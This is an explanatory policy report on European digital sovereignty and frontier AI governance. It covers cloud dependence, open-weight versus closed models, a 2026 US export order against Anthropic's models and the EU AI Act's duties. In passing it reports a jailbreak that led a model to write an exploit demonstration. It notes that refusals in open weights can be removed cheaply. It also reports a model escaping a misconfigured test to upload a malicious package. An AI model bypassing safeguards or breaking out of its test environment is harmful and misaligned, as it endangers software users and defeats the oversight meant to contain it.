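# European digital sovereignty and the safety governance of frontier AI

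## What European digital sovereignty means for AI

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or union to choose, control and keep using the technology it depends on. In the European Union, the phrase was once a specialist term in digital policy, but heads of government now apply it to artificial intelligence as well as to chips, data and cloud services (computing that customers rent over the internet). The change stems from a long dependence on foreign suppliers. According to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the EU relies on them for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while three American companies hold over 70%. In AI, the think tank Centre for Future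 Generations estimates in *The geopolitics of AGI* that Europe has about 5% of the world's computing capacity, against roughly 75% for the United States, and that European models are six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones.

Digital sovereignty has no settled definition. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, a history of the idea for the Atlantic Council, complain that this vagueness lets everyone define it to suit their own argument. The official definitions tend to support their complaint. The *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), a non-binding text by the member states, describes it as the ability to act autonomously and "to freely choose their own solutions", and calls self-sufficiency neither realistic nor desirable. France and Germany tried to be more exact in a joint paper, which the German digital ministry (BMDS) released with *Deutschland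 und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026). The paper lists six dimensions, including enforceable law, protected data and home-grown technical skill, and lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. That is sensible for a procurement office, but it leaves open which dimension should take priority when two conflict.

### Three aims that can collide

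For AI, the definitions reduce to three aims. Some people mainly want secure access to foreign models, so that a European hospital or bank can keep using the best system available, whoever makes it. Others want legal control, so that EU law binds the companies that serve Europeans and foreign courts and agencies cannot reach European data. A third group wants Europe to be able to build its own models, which is the most expensive aim. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told the interviewer Tom Reed that a group of allied democracies would need roughly $500 billion over four years to build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

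Securing access to the best AI models and building AI in Europe are goals that conflict over who gets Europe's electricity and industrial data. In June 2026 a group of AI researchers published *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe loses access to the best models and declines. *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, a critique by Frederike Kaltheuner, summarises their remedy as a huge programme of data centres for running models, built with American cloud companies in return for guaranteed access. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, rejects that bargain and a related one in which America supplies the models and Europe the factories. She argues that bargaining power depends on having an alternative, and that a manufacturer whose plant runs on one company's model and servers has none, whatever the contract promised. Her evidence comes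 from app stores and search engines, not yet from AI contracts. The disagreement is largely a factual one about whether freely downloadable models are now good enough to be that alternative, and Caffarra thinks they nearly are.

Legal control and access had come into conflict years earlier, in negotiations over a security certificate for cloud services. France wanted criteria that would in practice have shut out the big American providers. The Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Ireland resisted, and the talks stalled. *Toward European Digital Sovereignty* (Chimits, Lebaudy and Vauchelle, 2026) explains that the choice was hard because the best available defences against Chinese and Russian hackers were American. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, faces a similar problem. Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, told Science|Business in *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message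 about consequences of European inaction* that the act presumes American companies will not want to lose the European market. If computing power becomes scarce, as Juijn expects, they could leave and serve other customers.

Efforts to build AI in Europe can conflict with efforts to control it through European law. At a summit on digital sovereignty in November 2025, France and Germany backed a pause in some of the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, as part of a drive to simplify the rules for business. Those duties concern AI in settings such as hiring and policing, not the makers of frontier models, but the governments were loosening Europe's own law in the name of European strength. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, doubts that such trade-offs help. She blames Europe's lag far more on thin venture capital, a fragmented market and reliance on foreign clouds than on regulation.

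Some writers try to avoid these conflicts by setting a more limited goal. Simpson's *How a hybrid approach to AI sovereignty is shaping EU digital policy* reports the view that Europe needs sovereign AI for critical work such as defence and health care, but not for every commercial use. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* sets a similar standard for countries that cannot match the United States and China, which is to have enough capacity and choice to keep dependence from becoming subordination.

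### From surveillance to the off switch

The modern debate over European digital sovereignty began in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed how widely the US National Security Agency intercepted Europeans' communications. Lawsuits followed, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements under which companies sent personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020. Meta told American securities regulators that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. A third arrangement, from 2023, survived its first court challenge in September 2025, though the challenger has appealed.

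In 2018 the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which confirmed that American investigators can order any cloud company with a presence in the United States to hand over data, even from a server in Europe. Burwell and Propp point out that Belgium and several other EU countries give their own investigators comparable powers. Still, under the CLOUD Act, storing data in Frankfurt does not by itself prevent American investigators from obtaining it.

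The first big answer was Gaia-X, a Franco-German project for a network of trusted European cloud providers working under common rules. It produced standards, specifications and labels but barely changed the market. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, concluded that it was too late to build systematic challengers to the largest American cloud providers.

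The worry changed in early 2025, when the Trump administration briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and Europeans began to ask what would happen if Washington ordered American cloud companies to stop serving them. Burwell and Propp call this the fear of a "kill switch". Microsoft promised in April to fight any such order in court, but that doesn't guarantee the service would keep running. This fear also calls for different remedies, because encryption and local storage help protect data from foreign access but do nothing for a customer whose supplier has stopped service.

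EuroStack is a proposal to build European capacity at every layer from raw materials and chips to cloud services and AI. In March 2025, nearly a hundred industry leaders, including those of Airbus and the French cloud company OVHcloud, signed an open letter supporting it. According to Csernatoni, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, estimated in February 2025 that full digital independence would cost €300 billion over ten years, and suggested starting with a €10 billion fund.

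The European Commission published its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) in April. By then it had selected 13 "AI Factories", public supercomputing centres that help start-ups and researchers train models. The strongest have up to 25,000 advanced processors. The Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each. It hoped to mobilise €20 billion for them, much of it private, as part of a wider target of €200 billion for AI. It wrote openly of advancing towards artificial general intelligence, which it described as matching human capabilities. The formal call for the gigafactories was due by the end of 2025, but in June 2026 the Commission was still describing it as about to open.

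The political push for digital sovereignty peaked at the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty, which the German and French digital ministries hosted in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron attended, as did ministers from 23 member states, according to the German Federal Chancellor's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*. All 27 member states had already adopted the Declaration, which Austria had initiated, according to the Council of the EU's *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). The Declaration covers deepfakes, disinformation and cyberattacks, but not the dangers of the most capable AI models or who should examine them. Verfassungsblog's *EU’s Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (2025) criticizes the signatories for neglecting fundamental rights and the enforcement of EU law against powerful foreign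 companies.

*Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that the fear stopped being hypothetical seven months later, when the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to restrict its most advanced models for users outside the United States.

### Who wants what

The Commission wants to achieve all three aims at once. Its AI Office both supervises the makers of general-purpose models and promotes European AI, two jobs that can conflict. Its main legislative proposal of June 2026, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), would grade cloud services by sovereignty.

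France has long argued for preferring European suppliers. Germany was reluctant for years, and its move towards the French position was probably the most important result of the Berlin summit. The two governments also identified seven areas for action. According to Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*, these include simpler digital rules, stricter protection for the most sensitive data and more open-source software in public offices.

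Mistral, the French developer of AI models, is the company that stands to gain most directly. At the summit, it announced joint products with the German software company SAP, aimed particularly at French and German public administrations. Four associations of companies that buy technology, Beltug, Cigref, CIO Platform Nederland and Voice, ask in their *Joint declaration on digital strategic autonomy and European sovereignty* for AI that runs on European computers and is not subject to foreign law.

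Mistral also signed Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), an open letter sent to Macron, Merz and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen days before the summit. So did the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Wikimedia Europe and an organisation called Public AI. They want governments to buy open-source AI, fund its maintenance, reserve public computing power for it and release public data for training. Openness can help a company compete with richer American rivals, while a watchdog presumably cares more about being able to inspect the models. Advocates of public AI also want public or non-profit bodies to fund, govern or run the models and the computers. Bria (2026) makes the most ambitious version of this case in *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, arguing that AI, data and computing power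 should be global public goods and that EuroStack is Europe's way of contributing to them.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The safeguards that can work depend largely on who holds the file.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model file and lets people use it only through an interface, such as a chat page or a paid connection for other software. Anthropic's Claude works this way. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can filter questions and answers, watch for patterns of misuse, ban accounts, fix a flaw for everyone at once or withdraw the model. These controls add to the refusals trained into the model. However, outsiders see only what the developer chooses or the law compels it to show, and the developer can use the same controls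 to cut off an entire country.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nobody can revoke a copy on a European server, which is much of its appeal for sovereignty, but this also means nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Before release, the developer can test the model, keep hazardous material out of its training data and train it to refuse harmful requests. Downloaded copies keep those refusals, but a user with some skill and hardware can train them away, and separate filters work only while whoever runs the model leaves them on. Anyone who hosts the model for others on their own machines can still monitor and ban users, but only their own customers, and a banned customer can download the model.

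Fully open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, come with their training data, code and methods as well as their weights. Their developers have no more control over misuse than developers who release only the weights, but outsiders can inspect the models more thoroughly. They can search the data for dangerous or unlawful material, trace a behaviour to its source, and check a developer's claim to have filtered something out. They can also repeat the training without the safety steps. Mozilla and its co-signatories write that open source "enables independent audits", a claim that holds best for fully open models. An auditor with only the weights can probe how a model behaves and what happens inside it, but has to rely on what the developer says about the data.

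### Oversight, accountability and diffusion

One of three tests for judging how a sovereignty measure affects safety is oversight, meaning whether someone independent can examine a model and stop it. Often one is much easier than the other. A regulator with legal powers can stop a closed model with an order to one company, but may struggle to examine it. An open-weight model is easy to examine but nearly impossible to stop once copies have spread. Europeans face a further problem with American models, because the company that can stop such a model answers first to American authorities.

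Accountability concerns who must answer for harm, and before whom. The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. But if one company publishes the weights, another alters them, a third hosts the result and a clinic uses it on patients, each can blame the others. A European court can at least reach a European provider with offices and money in Europe more easily than one in California or Hangzhou, so accountability is the test on which sovereignty has the most obvious chance of helping.

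Diffusion concerns who gains a dangerous capability without safeguards. A model's release should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools, which researchers call marginal risk. A European open-weight model well behind the best downloadable models probably adds little, but one at the frontier could add a great deal. Europe's release decisions therefore matter more as its models improve. *The AI Scenario for Europe?*, a summary of *Europe 2031*, describes a powerful open-source model setting off a wave of ransomware in 2027. The scenario is fiction, not evidence, but it is a concrete example of what people fear.

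All three tests are relevant to decentralization, the goal of having many developers, hosts and copies of models instead of a few companies in two countries. Its supporters begin with the danger of a single point of control. If one government can switch off the AI that hospitals, banks and ministries rely on, every other safeguard depends on that government's goodwill. With many suppliers, customers can leave a bad one, and competition restrains prices. Researchers can study models without asking permission, and may find flaws that a company would have missed or kept quiet. Smaller languages and local needs get attention that a global company has little reason to give them. Supporters also see concentration as a safety risk, because any democracy would find it hard to discipline a handful of companies that know more than their regulators and that whole economies cannot do without.

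Opponents reply that AI safety depends on being able to count and reach the people who hold dangerous models. A government can closely inspect five developers but not five hundred hosts, and protection against misuse is only as strong as the least careful host. Copies of a model also remain in circulation after a decision to withdraw it. More developers may mean more competitive pressure to release early, and more parties to persuade if governments ever need everyone to slow down. Spreading scarce money, chips and expertise over many projects may also produce models too weak to free anyone from dependence, and safety teams too small to test them properly. Among those who take this view, the London think tank Chatham House advises countries to invest in one or two specialities and trade them for guaranteed long-term access to the leading companies' models.

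## How American decisions cut off European access in 2026

Europeans went without access to American AI models twice in 2026, for different reasons. In the spring, Anthropic chose who could try its new model and included no EU institution. In June, the US government ordered the company to keep two newer models from foreigners, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The wait that began in the spring lasted much longer than the June cutoff and did more to keep European examiners away from a dangerous model, though it drew far less attention.

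### Five months outside Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as better than most human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Because this skill can be used to break into systems as well as to repair them, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Before June, the only early users in Europe were British, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*.

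Restricting a hacking tool to a few known users is a sensible way to slow its spread, but it denies access to others who run much of the same software. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access to Mythos after learning that it had found vulnerabilities in systems that European banks and governments rely on. Thirty members of the European Parliament asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to secure access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing, citing short notice. A week later, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, was offering the EU access to a new model of its own, according to IAPP.

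Commission officials then travelled to San Francisco, and after a meeting on 29 May Anthropic invited ENISA to join Glasswing. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) puts the EU's access about two months behind that of the first American organisations, but at that point the EU had only an offer. *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* (Pisonero Hernández) reported at the time that both sides still had to agree on "secure access" at the European end. An ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not yet use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Part of the delay therefore arose in Europe, because the EU had no mechanism for handling such a model safely.

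ENISA began testing in September, five months after the April announcement. By then the model was Mythos 5, a successor, and Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which it did not share with the agency. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use the model only for defence. ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, so the wait was avoidable. The delay also weakened oversight, because Europeans learned of a safety incident from the developer rather than from their own examiner. The day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a badly configured test and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

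On 2 August, the Commission had gained the legal power to demand access. It has not said whether that power or the parliamentary pressure led to the agreement.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners.

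Within days the US government learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior officials then held a series of tense calls. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Politico separately reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

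The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Washington time. It took effect immediately and barred every foreign national from both models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A billing address or an internet connection shows roughly where a customer is, but the order depended on citizenship. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all users, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

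Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic disputed both the danger and the remedy in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, despite thousands of hours of attempts before launch by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

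Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. Judged by marginal risk, this bypass therefore added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. The evidence comes from a company that badly wanted its product back on sale, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter to the government. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

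Anthropic had also helped make the case against itself by saying publicly in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote on X that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

### Why servers in Europe would not have helped

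The government used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something its competitors may still do without one. The department had not applied such letters to an AI model before, but according to Just Security it had used them fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Anthropic now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer the two models to any foreign person. The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. A French engineer in San Francisco therefore lost access, as did a French bank in Paris.

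The ban would have applied even if Anthropic had run Fable in a data centre near Frankfurt for European customers only, because the company would still have been American and the customers foreign. Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, suggests that Europe could gain leverage by hosting the data centres American developers need. A reader replied under the essay that Europe could host every machine and still find the switch "wired to legal jurisdiction rather than geography". The reader is right about the law, but Shamir's argument was about leverage. Washington might hesitate to cut off a region that runs much of American companies' computing, though Europe would still be relying on American restraint.

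Lawyers doubt that Lutnick had the authority he claimed. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that letting a customer use software remotely is not an export, because the customer never receives the program. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it. Lutnick also used one of the letter's two provisions to restrict Canadians and Danes, although it concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China and Russia.

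The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access begins to look like a transfer of the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers a counterexample from ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

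Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order a week later. These legal doubts did not help European users in the meantime, because Anthropic obeyed on the first evening, as almost any American company would. A contract with a European customer could not have prevented this. The export rules exempt software that is already in wide circulation, so a freely downloadable model would presumably be much harder to withdraw in this way.

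### Negotiating with the White House

Virkkunen's response was conciliatory. "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk," she wrote on social media, as reported in The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). She described powerful models as a shared global challenge and asked for cooperation on them. A Commission spokesman told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder.

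The EU then took the matter to the White House because Anthropic could not restore access on its own. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the bodies that lost access, although the agency was still waiting for it. The talks seem to have achieved little. Britain had asked for an exemption, and the White House told Downing Street there was "zero chance". Amodei had more success when he met President Trump at the G7 summit in France. Trump said afterwards that he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat.

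Access returned in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of "trusted partners", and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement altogether, and on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the cutoff, Fable 5 became available again worldwide. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic discussed its foreign partners with the government.

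Alongside the settlement, and perhaps in return for it, Anthropic promised to give US government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with help from its staff and a share of its computing power. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks to the government quickly. Anthropic hoped these commitments might become a template for global coordination, but it offered European regulators nothing comparable.

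The next restriction may be harder to see. On the day Lutnick made the first exemptions, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its newest models first to a small group of trusted partners. Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June inviting developers to share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release and to choose early users together with officials. The scheme is voluntary, but S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, reminded companies in July of the "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out. If officials settle the list of users before launch, Europeans will wait for access, as they did for Mythos, rather than lose access they already have.

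### A safety recall, or an order without rules

Kessler told a House committee that the June order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". If so, the United States did what many people worried about AI want governments to be able to do when it stopped a frontier model everywhere within hours. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Europeans also got whatever protection this gave, at a time when the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers.

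This reading is awkward for advocates of sovereignty, because Washington could not order a recall like this one for a model outside its control. It would be safe for Europe to seek such a model only if a European authority had the expertise to evaluate it and the power to stop its use.

But the order was oddly designed for a safety recall. A jailbreak is as useful to criminals in the United States as to those abroad, yet the order let Americans keep using the model. It became a general recall only because Anthropic could not separate American users from others. Shamir thinks it plausible that officials wanted Fable off for everyone and used export law because it was available. Even so, they did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which according to Anthropic could do the same things. They first restored access to Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, for Americans defending critical infrastructure.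 That is defensible as security policy, but it suggests officials cared more about who had the model than whether it was safe.

The complaint about procedure is better supported. The order was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it, and said that the law did not require them to. Six days after the order, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what criteria he had applied, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem and who would decide when access could return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic got several hours of phone calls, but its customers and America's allies got nothing.

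The history between the administration and Anthropic also invites suspicion. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a Pentagon contract. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the June order was a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". The motive matters less to Europe than the method, because without published criteria a European government cannot predict the next order, offer evidence against it or earn an exemption. Britain got no exemption even though its own institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided they do so through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

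A government can be right about a danger and still handle it badly, so Europe has to prepare for both. It needs European evaluators who can check American warnings and a fallback that users have already tried. Europe does not have to own a frontier model to have either, although owning one would help with the fallback.

### How much the cutoff hurt

Most European politicians concluded that depending on AI controlled by others was a risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, likened the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. In Britain, the former armed forces minister Al Carns said that hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Much of the attention turned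 to Mistral, the French AI developer.

Shamir considered the short-term harm small. Writing a week before the first exemptions, Shamir correctly expected Washington and Anthropic to reach a deal, partly because the order also locked out foreign employees whom Anthropic needed to develop its models. Shamir also argued that most work in the European economy did not require the best model, that users could switch to GPT-5.5 or to downloadable models a few months behind, and that European administrations had not yet built American models deeply into their services. The argument relies on the available substitutes rather than measured losses, but it is persuasive for a model that had been on sale for three days.

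A longer cutoff would be more worrying. OpenAI's restricted release a week later showed that a second American supplier offers little protection against the American government. That government cannot cut off Chinese models, which reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. But switching to them also carries a safety risk, because nobody can monitor or ban the users of a downloaded model. A government that cuts foreigners off to prevent misuse may push some of them towards models with weaker safeguards.

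Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued instead that "Europe is better off without these models" because they pose serious cybersecurity risks and their safeguards are inadequate. She also warned against building on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight, so she saw the cutoff as a reason to rely less on such models rather than demand them back. Shamir objects that defenders need the best models to find and repair flaws before attackers do. Shamir has the better argument, at least for cyberattacks, because someone using Mythos or its equivalent can attack a Finnish power company from anywhere. European abstention would deprive defenders of the tool without stopping attackers from using it. Salla's reasoning makes a much stronger case for stopping a dangerous model everywhere, which happened almost by accident for two weeks in June.

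The Commission responded on 7 July with an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, quote its call for Europe to develop its own frontier models, at a cost of hundreds of billions of euros, much of it private. The plan also promises a "European Blueprint" for access to advanced models, with contingency measures in case a provider or a foreign authority withdraws one. Sevenard and Cook regard a fallback as no substitute for models that outsiders cannot switch off. However, a fallback is far cheaper and could be ready much sooner. As part of the same effort, the Commission and ENISA are preparing a secure platform, due by the end of 2026, on which Europeans can test advanced models themselves.

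## What EU law can demand of frontier developers

The AI Act is the EU's main instrument for overseeing models like Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, applies to every provider that puts one on the European market. Providers have had duties under it since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could only urge them to comply until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them. How effective that power is depends on which duties apply to a model and whether the AI Office has the staff and reach to enforce them.

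### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 gives every provider four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of its training data using the AI Office's template. The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 53*, also requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, which must keep their trade secrets confidential.

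These duties concern documentation and copyright rather than safety. A provider could meet all four with a model that helps users make a nerve agent, as long as the documentation accurately described the model's training and tests.

Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the two documentation duties if their licence lets anyone use, modify and pass on the model, and if they publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. According to *Navigating the AI Act*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, such developers also need not appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere, but the copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires large companies to ask permission.

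The usual argument for the exemption for open-source models is that openness promotes research and is itself a form of transparency. But if a developer publishes only the weights, the AI Office may know less about how the developer trained and tested the model than it knows about a closed one.

The AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers of open-weight frontier models therefore have the same duties as developers of closed ones. Openness is no substitute for precautions at this level of risk, because a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.

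### The compute threshold

A model falls into the systemic-risk class if it reaches a defined level of capability or if the Commission designates it (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Because capability is hard to measure in advance, the act uses training compute as a stand-in and presumes that a model has reached that level once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, and the Commission must publish a list of the models in the class.

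Outsiders can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. For each token, the computer multiplies every active parameter by a number and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. The formula uses active parameters because many recent models are divided into parts and use only some of those parts for each token.

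Apertus, a fully open model from Swiss public institutions, has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under two-thirds of the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP and the model would cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. That is a plausible amount of text for a large developer, since Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Mistral knows whether Large 4 crosses the threshold, but the public cannot work it out, because the company does not appear to have published a token count or a compute figure for the model, or to have said whether it has notified the Commission.

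The formula also leaves out computation that counts under the act. A recital to the act includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data in the total, as well as the main training run. Suppose Mistral had trained Large 4 on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but later training that used another 14% would take the model over it. Developers now use a great deal of computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes, so an estimate from the main run alone can easily be too low. The formula also omits some of the computation needed to process long documents.

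A more serious weakness is that compute is an increasingly poor guide to danger. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1 came close to the best American reasoning models of its day with about a third of the compute that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. Distillation can also make a model more capable than its own training compute suggests. The Commission has the power to designate such models below the threshold, but it must first identify them.

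The Commission also relies on providers to report honestly. In November 2026, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers themselves declare. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results itself (reported in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

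### What systemic risk adds

Article 55 of the AI Act sets safety duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines it runs on from attack. The systemic risks they must address include those that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as those from its sale or use (text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model among these risks.

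The provider does all of this itself. Unlike a new medicine, a frontier model does not need approval from a European authority before its release. The AI Office can examine the provider's work and object to it, but unless it acts early, people will already be using the model when it objects.

### Who answers for a modified model

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself, with duties limited to the modification. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

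This rule protects small firms that adapt a model for legal or medical work, but it is poorly suited to preventing misuse. Removing a model's trained refusals takes very little compute. Fine-tuning a model with 49 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the amount that would make the modifier a provider. Since the one-third threshold is only indicative, the Commission could argue that removing safeguards changes the systemic risk regardless of the compute used. But a company that published such a version could reasonably argue that it was not a provider, and the AI Office would probably never contact an anonymous user who published one.

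### The Code of Practice

The act describes its duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice sets out specific steps for meeting them. Independent experts drafted the Code in consultation with companies, researchers and civic groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for systemic-risk models. Providers can use the Code to show that they comply with the act, and those that don't sign it have to prove their compliance to the Commission by other adequate means. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that non-signatories can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

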